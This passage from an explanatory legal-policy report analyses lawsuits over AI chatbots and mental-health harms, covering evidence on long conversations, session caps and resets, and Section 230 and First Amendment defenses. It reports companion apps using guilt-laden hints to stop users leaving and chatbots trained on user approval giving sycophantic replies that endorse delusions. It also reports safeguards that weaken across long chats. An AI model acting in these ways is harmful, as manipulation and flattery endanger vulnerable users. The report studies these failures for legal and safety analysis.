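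An 82-second effect is not an injury, and nobody measured whether it lasts over weeks of use. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it does not seem to depend on a long relationship. A short session limit would therefore probably not solve this problem.

The study also doesn't establish who designed the behavior. Character.AI advertises "user-created Characters", and the researchers tested popular characters there and on two similar apps. If another user wrote a character as a possessive boyfriend, the company could invoke Section 230 by arguing that the possessiveness came from that user. That argument would be weaker for Replika, which offers a single companion of its own.

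Flourish is an example of a companion that lets users leave. A company could have its software recognize a goodbye and answer with a short farewell that asks no question. The researchers found goodbyes in real chat logs with a list of only 60 expressions. People used these expressions in just 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than 50% of the longest ones, so such a rule would apply most often to heavy users.

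General-purpose assistants can prolong a conversation in less dramatic ways. The Raines object to replies that invited another message, and clinicians have found such invitations in conversations about suicide risk. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that 14% of the replies in one test of such conversations encouraged the user to continue. The paper on that test, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), reports that these invitations became rarer as a conversation went on, but so did referrals to a specific source of help. An invitation to keep talking may be the right response to someone in danger, provided it does not replace the referral.

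### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the August post that the Raines cite in their complaint, says that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at the first sign of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. The post gives plaintiffs a very clear description of a risk that grows with use. But OpenAI did not say how often this happens or after how many messages, and later tests suggest that length is only part of the cause.

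Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write an ordinary 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with things like a message to a friend or a meal made from pasta and an egg. The user also gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as not sleeping well. The hints came either all together in the last message or one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers decided how strong a response each of nine scenarios called for, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table shows how often each model's final reply met that standard across more than 7,400 conversations, some of which had no hints.

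| Model | All hints in one message | One hint at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The two versions of the conversation were equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. Most of the models failed to combine small signs that appeared separately. A person could get through 21 turns in well under an hour, so a two-hour cap would not have interrupted any of these conversations.

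The support workers set a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of the conversations where the hints came separately, but usually a weaker form than the workers wanted. Another Claude model graded the replies, which might look like favoritism given the results, but one of the researchers graded 80 replies without knowing how the hints had arrived and closely agreed with it. The more serious limitation is that the researchers tested the models without the system prompts, memory and safety software used in products, so ChatGPT may do better than GPT-5.5 did here.

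The researchers suggest that written guidelines may partly explain the gap between companies, though their data cannot confirm this. Anthropic asks Claude to offer information a user would want but hasn't asked for, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from overriding what the user has requested. If the researchers are right, the weakness comes partly from OpenAI's written instructions, which are easy to describe as part of the product's design.

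Other researchers have tried to isolate length. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements into therapy and synthetic transcripts after as many as 200 turns, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The models got worse as the transcripts grew, while the clinicians scored 0.86 out of 1 on both the shortest and longest transcripts, on a measure that penalizes missed cases and false alarms. Even at 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models beat the clinicians. The content of the earlier conversation also mattered, and the models did worst when it was adversarial. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, also found that three small models gave far fewer safe replies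 as a simulated user kept pressing them.

A model can also fail to give timely help within five messages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, wrote eight short scripts of rising suicide risk and tested them on ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. In an ordinary back-and-forth, the chatbots gave appropriate and timely help in 12 of 24 cases. When the researchers pasted the user's messages together into a new chat and told the chatbot to consider all of them, that rose to 21. The instruction may explain much of the difference. ChatGPT did equally well in both formats.

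The claim that long conversations are dangerous covers several possible failures. The model may lose track of its instructions, follow the direction the user has set, or miss warning signs that are far apart in the conversation. An expert who testifies for a family will have to say which of these happened, because each requires a different fix.

OpenAI reports large improvements since 2025. The Decoder relayed its claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on May 14, reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses during long chats involving suicide or self-harm, and a 16% improvement in those involving danger to others. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The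 tests used deliberately difficult cases, so the results would not describe ordinary use.

### What the trial of heavy use can show

Long sessions might harm people even if every reply is acceptable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical viewpoint article, argues that users can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. A claim based on this kind of harm would rest on the feature alone, since a jury would not have to read the conversation. It would need evidence that time spent with a chatbot causes harm, and lawyers are most likely to cite the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI.

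Heavier users in that trial were lonelier and more dependent, and they also socialized less and showed more problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial loneliness and sociability, so the result does not simply reflect lonely people choosing to chat more. But the adjustment would not account for changes during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

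The researchers randomly assigned whether people used voice or text and what kind of topic they discussed, but not how long they talked beyond the daily minimum, so a lawyer would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that longer use causes loneliness.

Participants were less lonely on average after four weeks, but the study also had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused the change. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the study first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, when any early effect would already have happened.

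"Heavy" use in the trial was also light compared with the use alleged in the lawsuits. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28, about an eighth of what the Raines allege for their son in March 2025. A company could argue that the trial's results don't apply to four-hour sessions, and a family could reply that a problem visible at 28 minutes is unlikely to disappear at 240, but neither argument is evidence about longer use.

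Limiting only emotional conversations could miss some users at risk of dependence. Among people who talked for longer, those assigned impersonal subjects became more dependent than those who could discuss anything. A student who relies on ChatGPT for every decision about her coursework might also be at risk, though the trial cannot establish that the time she spent caused her reliance.

A better test would randomly give some users a daily limit and leave others without one. OpenAI could run it more easily than anyone else.

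### When a cap reduces the risk

To see what a limit has to do to be useful, suppose that a hypothetical chatbot gives a dangerous reply on 0.1% of turns and that each turn is independent of the others. The chance that 100 turns are all safe is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 9.5%. Over 1,000 turns, the chance of at least one rises to 63%.

If the company caps every chat at 100 turns and the user opens ten chats in a row, the total is still 1,000 turns and the risk is still 63%. Under these assumptions, the cap annoys the user and doesn't protect him. It helps only if failures become more common as a chat gets longer, or if the interruption itself does some good, for instance because he goes to bed.

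| Invented pattern of use | Dangerous replies per turn | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One chat of 100 turns | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One chat of 1,000 turns | 0.1% | 63% |
| Ten chats of 100 turns | 0.1% | 63% |
| One chat of 1,000 turns | 0.1% for the first 100 turns, then 0.2% | 85% |
| Five chats of 100 turns, after which the user stops | 0.1% | 39% |

If the failure rate doubles after the first 100 turns, a cap that splits the long chat into ten lowers the risk of a dangerous reply from 85% to 63%. A plaintiff who had received such a reply could then show only about a one-in-four chance that the cap would have prevented it. If the cap also led him to stop after five chats, the risk would fall to 39%, and the chance that it would have prevented the reply would rise to about 54%, just over the usual civil standard. In this example, a missing cap is a plausible cause of the injury only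 when a new chat is safer and people take the break.

Turns in a real conversation are not independent. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion once will probably endorse it again, because its earlier reply is part of the text it receives. Dangerous replies would then cluster in fewer conversations, and interrupting those conversations could help much more than the table implies. Also, a single dangerous reply does not necessarily harm anyone.

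### Caps, reminders, resets and forced endings

Complaints often ask for "limits" as if they were one safeguard, but the main designs interrupt different things.

| Design | What it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time cap | The session, whatever its subject | The user can go to another chatbot, or may be in crisis when time runs out |
| Break reminder | The user's attention, briefly | It is easy to dismiss |
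| Context reset | The effect of earlier messages on the model | It can erase warning signs |
| Ending at a warning sign | A conversation that has become dangerous | It depends on accurate detection and may abandon the user |

A time cap can apply to each chat or to the whole day, but on the invented figures only a daily cap is sure to reduce the number of turns. A two-hour cap like the one Meta accepted for teenagers would have cut Adam Raine's alleged use of ChatGPT in March roughly in half, though he could have spent the rest of the night on another service. The drawback is much greater for adults, since a programmer in the fifth hour of fixing a difficult bug would lose access for no reason. A company could reduce this drawback by letting adults turn the cap off, but the adults most attached to the chatbot would probably do so.

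Break reminders are much less burdensome. By August 2025 ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during "very long sessions", which OpenAI did not define. Character.AI had introduced reminders after an hour-long session by December 2024, and planned to stop teenagers from dismissing them "eventually", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). With that plan, the company in effect admitted that a reminder people can dismiss in a second may not do much. Some laws now require reminders, but a plaintiff who sues over a missing one still has to show that it would have made him stop.

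A context reset works on the model instead of the user. The software can start again without the earlier messages, or keep them and repeat the model's instructions. Kalinich and colleagues tried the second method and recovered a median of 89% of the accuracy that models had lost over long therapy transcripts, but only 38% after an adversarial conversation. A company would struggle to call this safeguard impractical, because repeating instructions costs little, the user need not notice, and nobody in distress loses access. However, the researchers tested whether models recognized suicidal statements, not how they replied to them.

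Erasing the earlier messages is riskier. If the software had erased them after turn 12 of the conversation about pasta and poor sleep, the model would have had only two of the five hints when it wrote its final reply. Persistent memory could supply the missing hints, but it could also carry the user's delusion into the new chat and defeat the purpose of the reset.

OpenAI's 2026 update offers a way around this. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across separate conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 39%, though OpenAI again did not state the starting rate. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. With such a system, a company could clear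 a conversation that had gone wrong and still keep a record that the user was in danger.

### Cutting off someone in crisis

The most drastic design ends the chat at a warning sign, as the Raines want ChatGPT to do when the subject is self-harm. Suppose a woman writes that she doesn't want to live, and the chat ends. She may have told nobody else, and she could feel rejected or hide such thoughts next time. Under the clinical standard that Liu and colleagues used, abruptly ending a conversation without a safe alternative is a major safety error, as is telling someone in acute danger to wait.

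False alarms are another drawback. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a therapy chatbot called Ash, reproduces an expert-style prompt that describes being flagged as "jarring and distressing" for people who are not suicidal. The claim is plausible, though it comes from an instruction to an automated judge and is not a measured result. Losing the conversation as well would presumably be worse.

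Detection also misses some people at risk. The automated judge found possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 576 of 10,000 real Ash sessions from September 2025. Ash's safety classifier had caught 300 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 276 and confirmed a risk in 45. If a forced ending triggered by that classifier had been the only safeguard, those 45 sessions would have continued without protection. But in 42 of them, the chatbot itself had told the user about a crisis line. A model can respond well to risks that a separate classifier misses, which is a reason not to replace its replies with a cutoff.

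Gentler interruptions are also possible. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which found that risk in nine chatbots typically built up over several turns, suggests checking each turn for early signs of escalation and revising the chatbot's reply before the user sees it, so that the conversation can continue without getting worse. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot called Sona, whose transcripts go to a classifier that can alert a human clinician. The classifier reads each transcript only after the interaction has ended, so a longer session delays any alert. OpenAI's own estimate implies that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and involving clinicians at that scale would require an enormous staff.

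Under the risk-utility test, a family would therefore do better to propose a design that hands the person over to human help than one that simply ends the conversation. The chatbot could discuss only the person's safety, offer a crisis line or a chosen contact, and stay available until the person reaches someone. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that this design abandons people.

Like a forced ending, a simple timer can cut off a user in the middle of a crisis. An exception could keep the chat open when the user seems to be in danger, but the software would have to analyze the conversation to apply it, and the limit would then depend on what the user is talking about.

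## Whether a feature can be separated from what the chatbot says

Critics of the lawsuits doubt that a feature can be blamed separately from the chatbot's words, because timers, notifications, memory and warmth all affect people through a conversation. If the critics are right, a feature claim is in effect a content claim, and the defenses that protect publishers should defeat both.

### The case against separating them

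Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, criticized Judge Kuhl's 2023 social media ruling for separating features from content. She had reasoned that endless scrolling and autoplay harm children whatever they are watching. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, Goldman answered that these features present other people's posts. If children are addicted, he asked, "addicted TO WHAT?" He thinks any claim about how material is arranged becomes a claim about the material itself, because every publisher arranges its material to keep people reading, and he calls trying to separate the two "futile". He also rejected the judge's comparison of features to a book's paper, because a book's cover is part of what the publisher expresses.

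FIRE reached a similar conclusion in *Garcia* by considering how people produce speech. Courts have protected the process of creating speech as well as the result, because a right to publish books would mean little if the government could forbid anyone to write them. In a 2010 case about tattoo parlors, for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to separate the making of pure speech from the finished work. FIRE regards choosing training data and fine-tuning a model as part of the same process, so in its view a lawsuit over a model's design would be an attack on the creation of speech.

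A federal trial judge in Illinois accepted much of this argument in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025). A boy called D.G. started playing video games at six and allegedly became addicted. He and his mother sued several companies, including Roblox, and argued that Roblox could fix its features without changing any content. According to Goldman's *Section 230 and the First Amendment Curtail An Online Videogame Addiction Lawsuit*, Judge April Perry compared this to banning cliffhangers at the ends of chapters and arguing that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content. She noted that the complaint used the word "content" 109 times. She dismissed the claims against Roblox but allowed the family to amend their complaint.

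Her comparison almost exactly fits a companion app that uses a cliffhanger, answering a user's goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say.

*What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, applies the objection to chatbots. It points out that almost everything an AI system does results from some design decision, including decisions about its memory and instructions. If calling something "design" were enough to avoid the protections for speech, those protections would cover hardly anything a chatbot writes. R Street would still allow claims over design decisions that are harmful independently of the information they convey, such as using age checks a company knows are ineffective.

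### The plaintiffs' reply

Plaintiffs answer that the distinction does exclude some claims, and a later ruling by Judge Kuhl supports them. In June 2024 she dismissed claims that school districts had brought against the social media companies. One Florida district wanted compensation for a sink that a student had damaged, allegedly because of a TikTok challenge video. Kuhl held that Section 230 barred any claim based on such videos. Snapchat's speed filter had encouraged dangerous driving, whereas here the encouragement came from the videos' content. Goldman asks whether this ruling is consistent with her earlier one on the children's claims. The two seem consistent, since the children's claims, unlike the sink claim, did not depend on any particular post.

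The privacy group EPIC similarly distinguishes removing hate speech, which involves judging what posts say, from ranking posts by how long they hold people's attention, which a company may do without regard to what they say. EPIC made this argument in support of California in a challenge to the state's limits on personalized feeds for children. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Edward Davila (2026) refused on August 5 to block those limits for TikTok, Meta and YouTube. EPIC reports that he agreed with its argument. The decision was preliminary and did not involve chatbots.

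The reply is less convincing for chatbots, because their makers' own models write the text. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student article by Dobson Santiago that supports some design claims, illustrates the problem by comparing a chatbot with a lawnmower. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but if a chatbot holds a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, its defect "consists in what it says to him".

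### Three tests

Judges and lawyers have used three different tests to decide whether a feature is separate from content.

The unchanged-message test comes from *Lemmon* and *Internet Brands*, and asks whether the company could meet its duty without changing any message.

The harmless-content test, drawn from Judge Kuhl's reasoning, is whether a feature would still hurt people if everything they read were harmless. To apply it to a chatbot, one can imagine a version that discusses only chess.

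The neutral-rule test, which comes from First Amendment law, is whether a duty applies in the same way regardless of a message's content. If a judge has to read the conversation to know whether the company breached the duty, the duty probably fails the test.

| Feature and proposed duty | Can the company comply without changing a message? | Could the feature harm someone who discusses only chess? | Does the duty apply whatever the message says? |
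|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation limit: stop after two hours a day | Mostly. Later replies never appear, but nobody rewrites any | Yes, through lost sleep or compulsive use | Yes |
| Unprompted messages: none unless the user turns them on | Mostly. The wording can stay the same, but fewer messages go out | Yes, by interrupting sleep or restarting compulsive use | Yes |
| Persistent memory: off by default for minors | No. Replies lose personal details | Doubtful | Yes, if it covers every kind of note |
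| Persona warmth: show less affection | No | Doubtful | No |

A daily cap separates well from what the chatbot says because it applies regardless of subject, and lost sleep is harmful whatever the chatbot said. The company can object that a cap reduces how much it says, but complying doesn't require it to favor one subject or opinion over another.

Notifications do almost as well, although the free-speech ruling on Snapchat's trophies remains an obstacle.

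Memory is harder to classify because switching it off is a content-neutral remedy, while the harm usually depends on what the chatbot says. Switching it off changes the text the model receives, and therefore many of its replies, but doesn't dictate what the company must have those replies say. In the experiments, the harm was that stored notes made replies more sycophantic, and a jury can't recognize a sycophantic reply without reading it. A chatbot that only remembers a user's favorite chess opening is unlikely to hurt him. A plaintiff might do better to allege that the company collected too much information about a child, but the company could then cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech.

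Warmth consists of words, so a duty to show less of it fails two of the tests outright. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make the claim harder still for plaintiffs. They suggest that the harmful part of a warm persona is its agreement with the user, not its friendliness, and agreement is the part that is most obviously content.

The April 2025 update suggests a narrower version of that claim. A duty not to reward replies in training merely because users liked them would apply regardless of subject or opinion, but it would change many replies. FIRE would call this regulating speech at its source. EPIC's distinction favors the plaintiff because the training signal measures approval rather than content.

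How a lawyer words the duty can matter more than which feature it concerns. The Raines want conversations about self-harm to end automatically, and that conversation limit fails the neutral-rule test. FIRE objects to a similar New York bill, which would shut some companion chatbots down for 24 hours after a user expresses possible self-harm.

An Arkansas law shows that a rule about a "feature" is not necessarily neutral toward content. The law made social media platforms liable for a design, algorithm or feature that they knew or should have known would cause certain harms. *Denying Everyone's Access to Lawful Speech to Protect a Vulnerable Few* (Calvert, 2026) lists these harms as buying a controlled substance, developing an eating disorder, attempting suicide, and becoming addicted to the platform. Only addiction is plausibly independent of what the user saw. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked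 the law in December 2025 (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). The court found that it prohibited too much protected speech relative to its legitimate uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

Unfortunately for plaintiffs, the features that are easiest to separate from content are also the ones with the weakest evidence of injury.

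### Whether Section 230 covers text that the company's model writes

Efforts to separate features from content began mostly as a way to avoid Section 230. That separation may be unnecessary for chatbots, because the statute protects a company only from claims over information that someone else provided. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates the disputed content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason.

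Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argues for immunity in response to the technology policy scholar Matt Perault, who thinks Section 230 doesn't protect ChatGPT because it helps create its output. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at a technology trade group, argued that a chatbot's output depends entirely on what the user asks for, so the user should be responsible for it. According to GZERO Media, she conceded that this would be hard to prove in court.

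This argument would be especially hard to make in a case like *Raine*, because a user who asks for help with homework and later mentions despair has not asked to become dependent on the software. Another version of the argument treats the chatbot as the other speaker, since its maker cannot predict each reply. But a chatbot has no money and cannot be sued. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar, has warned that immunity for AI output would leave people libeled by it with nobody to hold responsible.

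The most useful rulings so far come from two lawsuits in which plaintiffs blamed Meta for Facebook ads that promoted fraudulent investments in Chinese penny stocks. Judge Richard Seeborg, who also has the Soelberg estate's case against OpenAI, decided both on March 24, 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had used the scammers' message to generate new text and images for the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage, because the generated language was "still the creation of Meta" even though the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and he dismissed the case.

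Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that the statute covers text a model repeats word for word but not new text it writes. That reading would weaken Miers's argument, because a scammer's instructions to an advertising tool are at least as specific as most people's messages to a chatbot.

Some uses of AI remain protected. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal district court found that a platform does not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring. A chatbot company might also keep its protection for a web page that the chatbot quotes, or for a character description that another user wrote. Memory notes are less clear because the user supplied the information. If ChatGPT only showed a man his own earlier words, OpenAI could argue that it had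 merely stored them. But if the model used those words to write a reply endorsing his delusion, the endorsement would be new content that he had not supplied.

Chatbot companies have been slow to test the question. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported in October 2025 that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. OpenAI also left it out of its defense in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him to embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* attributes OpenAI's choice to caution, since a bad ruling could have weakened the company's protection in every later case.

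Courts in defamation cases are treating chatbot text much like text written by a person. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his lawsuit over false accusations that Google's Bard chatbot allegedly made about him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. A Munich court went further in 2026 and held that Google's AI search summaries are the company's own content, according to Techdirt. The Munich ruling doesn't bind U.S. courts, but its reasoning resembles Judge Seeborg's.

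### Anderson v. TikTok and its price

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended videos of a dangerous challenge to her. Her mother sued in a case that reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own expression, as it would text the company wrote, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims over them. Other appeals courts disagree, including the Fourth Circuit in a case about the Charleston church murders. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) identifies a three-way split among the courts that the Supreme Court has not resolved.

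A chatbot plaintiff can argue from *Anderson* that if a company speaks when it picks someone else's video, it certainly speaks when its model composes a sentence. The Third Circuit removed one defense by calling the output TikTok's expression, but a company can use that same description to claim First Amendment protection.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs had a similar problem. They had avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped write the ads, but in June 2026 Judge Seeborg dismissed their case because claims over Meta's own false statements about securities fell under federal securities law, which barred their state claims. Goldman calls this pattern the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo". For a family suing OpenAI, the corresponding obstacle is free speech.

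A company's defenses to these claims can conflict. A company that invokes Section 230 has to argue that the chatbot's words came from the user, while one that claims a speaker's rights has to argue that the words express its own choices. To avoid blame for the design, it may also want to argue that nobody could have predicted the words. A company can plead these defenses in the alternative, but a jury that heard all three might not believe any of them.

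### What the feature theory still does

Even if Section 230 does not cover generated text and a family could sue over the chatbot's words, lawyers still have good reasons to sue over its features.

The most immediate is strict liability, which is unavailable under both *Winter* and *Garcia* for a claim based only on words.

Negligence claims face a similar difficulty, because courts rarely find that publishers have a duty to protect their audiences from ideas. FIRE cites a 1979 Florida case against three television networks, in which a teenager had allegedly become addicted to violent programs and copied them. The court refused to impose a duty. Those networks, however, could not send alerts to a child's phone at three in the morning, as a company can now.

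The theory also affects the free-speech defense, which may now be its main use. Crowell & Moring's *Gaming Addiction Litigation* describes the same shift from Section 230 to the First Amendment in lawsuits over addictive video games, where Section 230 is a weaker defense because the developers make the reward systems themselves. This shift makes the neutral-rule test more important and the unchanged-message test less important, since the unchanged-message test was designed for Section 230 and Judge Perry gave it no weight on the constitutional question.

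Failure-to-warn claims are a useful addition to design-defect claims. Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm, expects them to matter more for AI than they did for social media, because a court can consider a missing warning without treating the claim as a direct attack on expression. These claims still raise a First Amendment issue, because a required warning makes the company say something it would rather not.

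### Moody, video games and the rights of listeners

Companies rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform makes editorial judgments when it compiles and arranges other people's speech, and that the resulting feed is the platform's own "expressive product" (quoted in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

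Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI companies make the same kind of choice when they select training data, set goals for a model's behavior and build its guardrails. OpenAI's Model Spec is good evidence for this, because people wrote it to decide how ChatGPT should talk. But the *Moody* majority expressly did not decide the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, regardless of any content standard. A model trained to please its users looks more like such a feed. If so, a company's most carefully considered rules about tone would have the most protection and unintended flattery would have the least.

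The older cases about media and violence also favor companies. *James v. Meow Media* (2002) arose after a 14-year-old shot and killed three girls at a Kentucky high school. Their parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit affirmed the dismissal. It held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting, that the boy's deliberate act broke the causal chain, and that the ideas and images in the games were not products. It also warned that liability for ideas would raise serious First Amendment problems. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children and confirmed that games are protected speech.

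The makers of those games knew nothing about the boy who played them, but a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just written that he wants to die. That difference matters for foreseeability.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense. In 1988 a California appeals court refused to apply *Weirum* to a singer whose fan had died by suicide, partly because the disc jockey had urged particular listeners on in real time, which a record cannot do. A chatbot also responds to a particular person in real time, but the Raines would still have to show that ChatGPT's replies created the danger as directly as the contest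 did.

Companies can also rely on their users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver mail containing foreign communist propaganda. Justice Brennan noted that the recipients had rights of their own, even if the foreign governments that sent the material had none. Dobson Santiago argues that the same reasoning applies to chatbots, so a court need not decide whether software can speak. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, sees avoiding that question as the argument's main attraction for Character Technologies.

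The argument needs a limit, because otherwise every regulation of a product that produces words would restrict what somebody hears. Dobson Santiago would protect output that conveys ideas or information and leave functional design outside the First Amendment, but telling the two apart again requires the three tests. A listener's right also fits some features badly, since nobody has an obvious interest in receiving notifications they never asked for.

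### Scholars on both sides

Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should cover AI output, largely because of what readers gain from it. Volokh does not think emotional manipulation changes that, since most great literature manipulates its readers. He told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide and that a jury should not decide whether that was unreasonable. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that if the output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to acknowledge more than two genders.

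That is the best argument for protection, because it does not depend on sympathy for any company. But a chatbot, unlike a Shakespeare play, can adapt what it says to a user who has told it she is suicidal.

Scholars on the other side often base their argument on intention. Hilbert describes Austin and Levy's "speech certainty" proposal, under which words count as a person's speech only if that person knows what they are saying when they say it. An engineer who trains a language model does not know what it will write to a particular user. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents many of the families, similarly calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation".

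This position is hard to square with a design-defect claim. The same lawyers tell juries that companies deliberately programmed their chatbots to be intimate, and FIRE quotes Garcia's complaint, which attributed the chatbot's statements to the defendants. The test also seems too strict in general, since a theater that stages improvised comedy doesn't know the lines in advance either.

Knowing that human intentions shaped a chatbot's output does little to settle whether anyone is responsible for it or whether it is protected expression. Hilbert and FIRE agree almost entirely about how chatbots work but reach different conclusions. Hilbert traces every output to the user's prompt and to human choices about the model's objective, training, deployment and monitoring, and concludes that each of the people involved may bear responsibility. FIRE lists many of the same choices and concludes that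 the output is protected expression.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, avoids the dispute over whether chatbot output is speech by pointing out that much speech, such as incitement and threats, is unprotected. Some states also make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. Her argument is probably the most promising one for plaintiffs whose evidence consists of terrible messages. FIRE is right that text that isn't speech cannot defame anyone, and the defamation cases suggest that courts will treat chatbot output as speech while still allowing some claims over it.

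The lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting may produce a ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, has asked the federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

### The scrutiny that a duty about tone would face

When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, and the law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which survive if they serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In lawsuits over harmful media, judges often skip this analysis and dismiss the claim unless the speech falls into an unprotected category, such as incitement.

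A chatbot that says "I'm so glad you told me" conveys something that "Noted" does not. Tone in this sense resembles the jacket in *Cohen v. California* (1971), which bore a vulgar protest against the draft. The Supreme Court overturned the wearer's conviction, reasoning that people choose words for their emotional force as well as their literal meaning. A family could instead compare a duty about tone to the limit on volume in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), where the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and let New York City control the sound level at concerts in Central Park. That comparison is weaker because volume can be turned down without changing the song.

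If the court treats the chatbot's output as speech, a general duty to make it less affectionate would probably face strict scrutiny. Other duties about the persona might face a less demanding standard.

| Duty concerning the persona | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not claim to be human when a user sincerely asks | Little protection | The claim is false and may mislead a customer, though a company could defend it as fiction in role-play |
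| Warn that a sympathetic reply may be less accurate | Lenient review, if the warning is factual and undisputed | Courts give more room to required disclosures about products |
| Do not train on users' approval alone | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict if the court accepts FIRE's view | The rule is neutral but changes what the model writes |
| Do not express love to a distressed user | Strict scrutiny or dismissal | A jury must judge the words and the subject |

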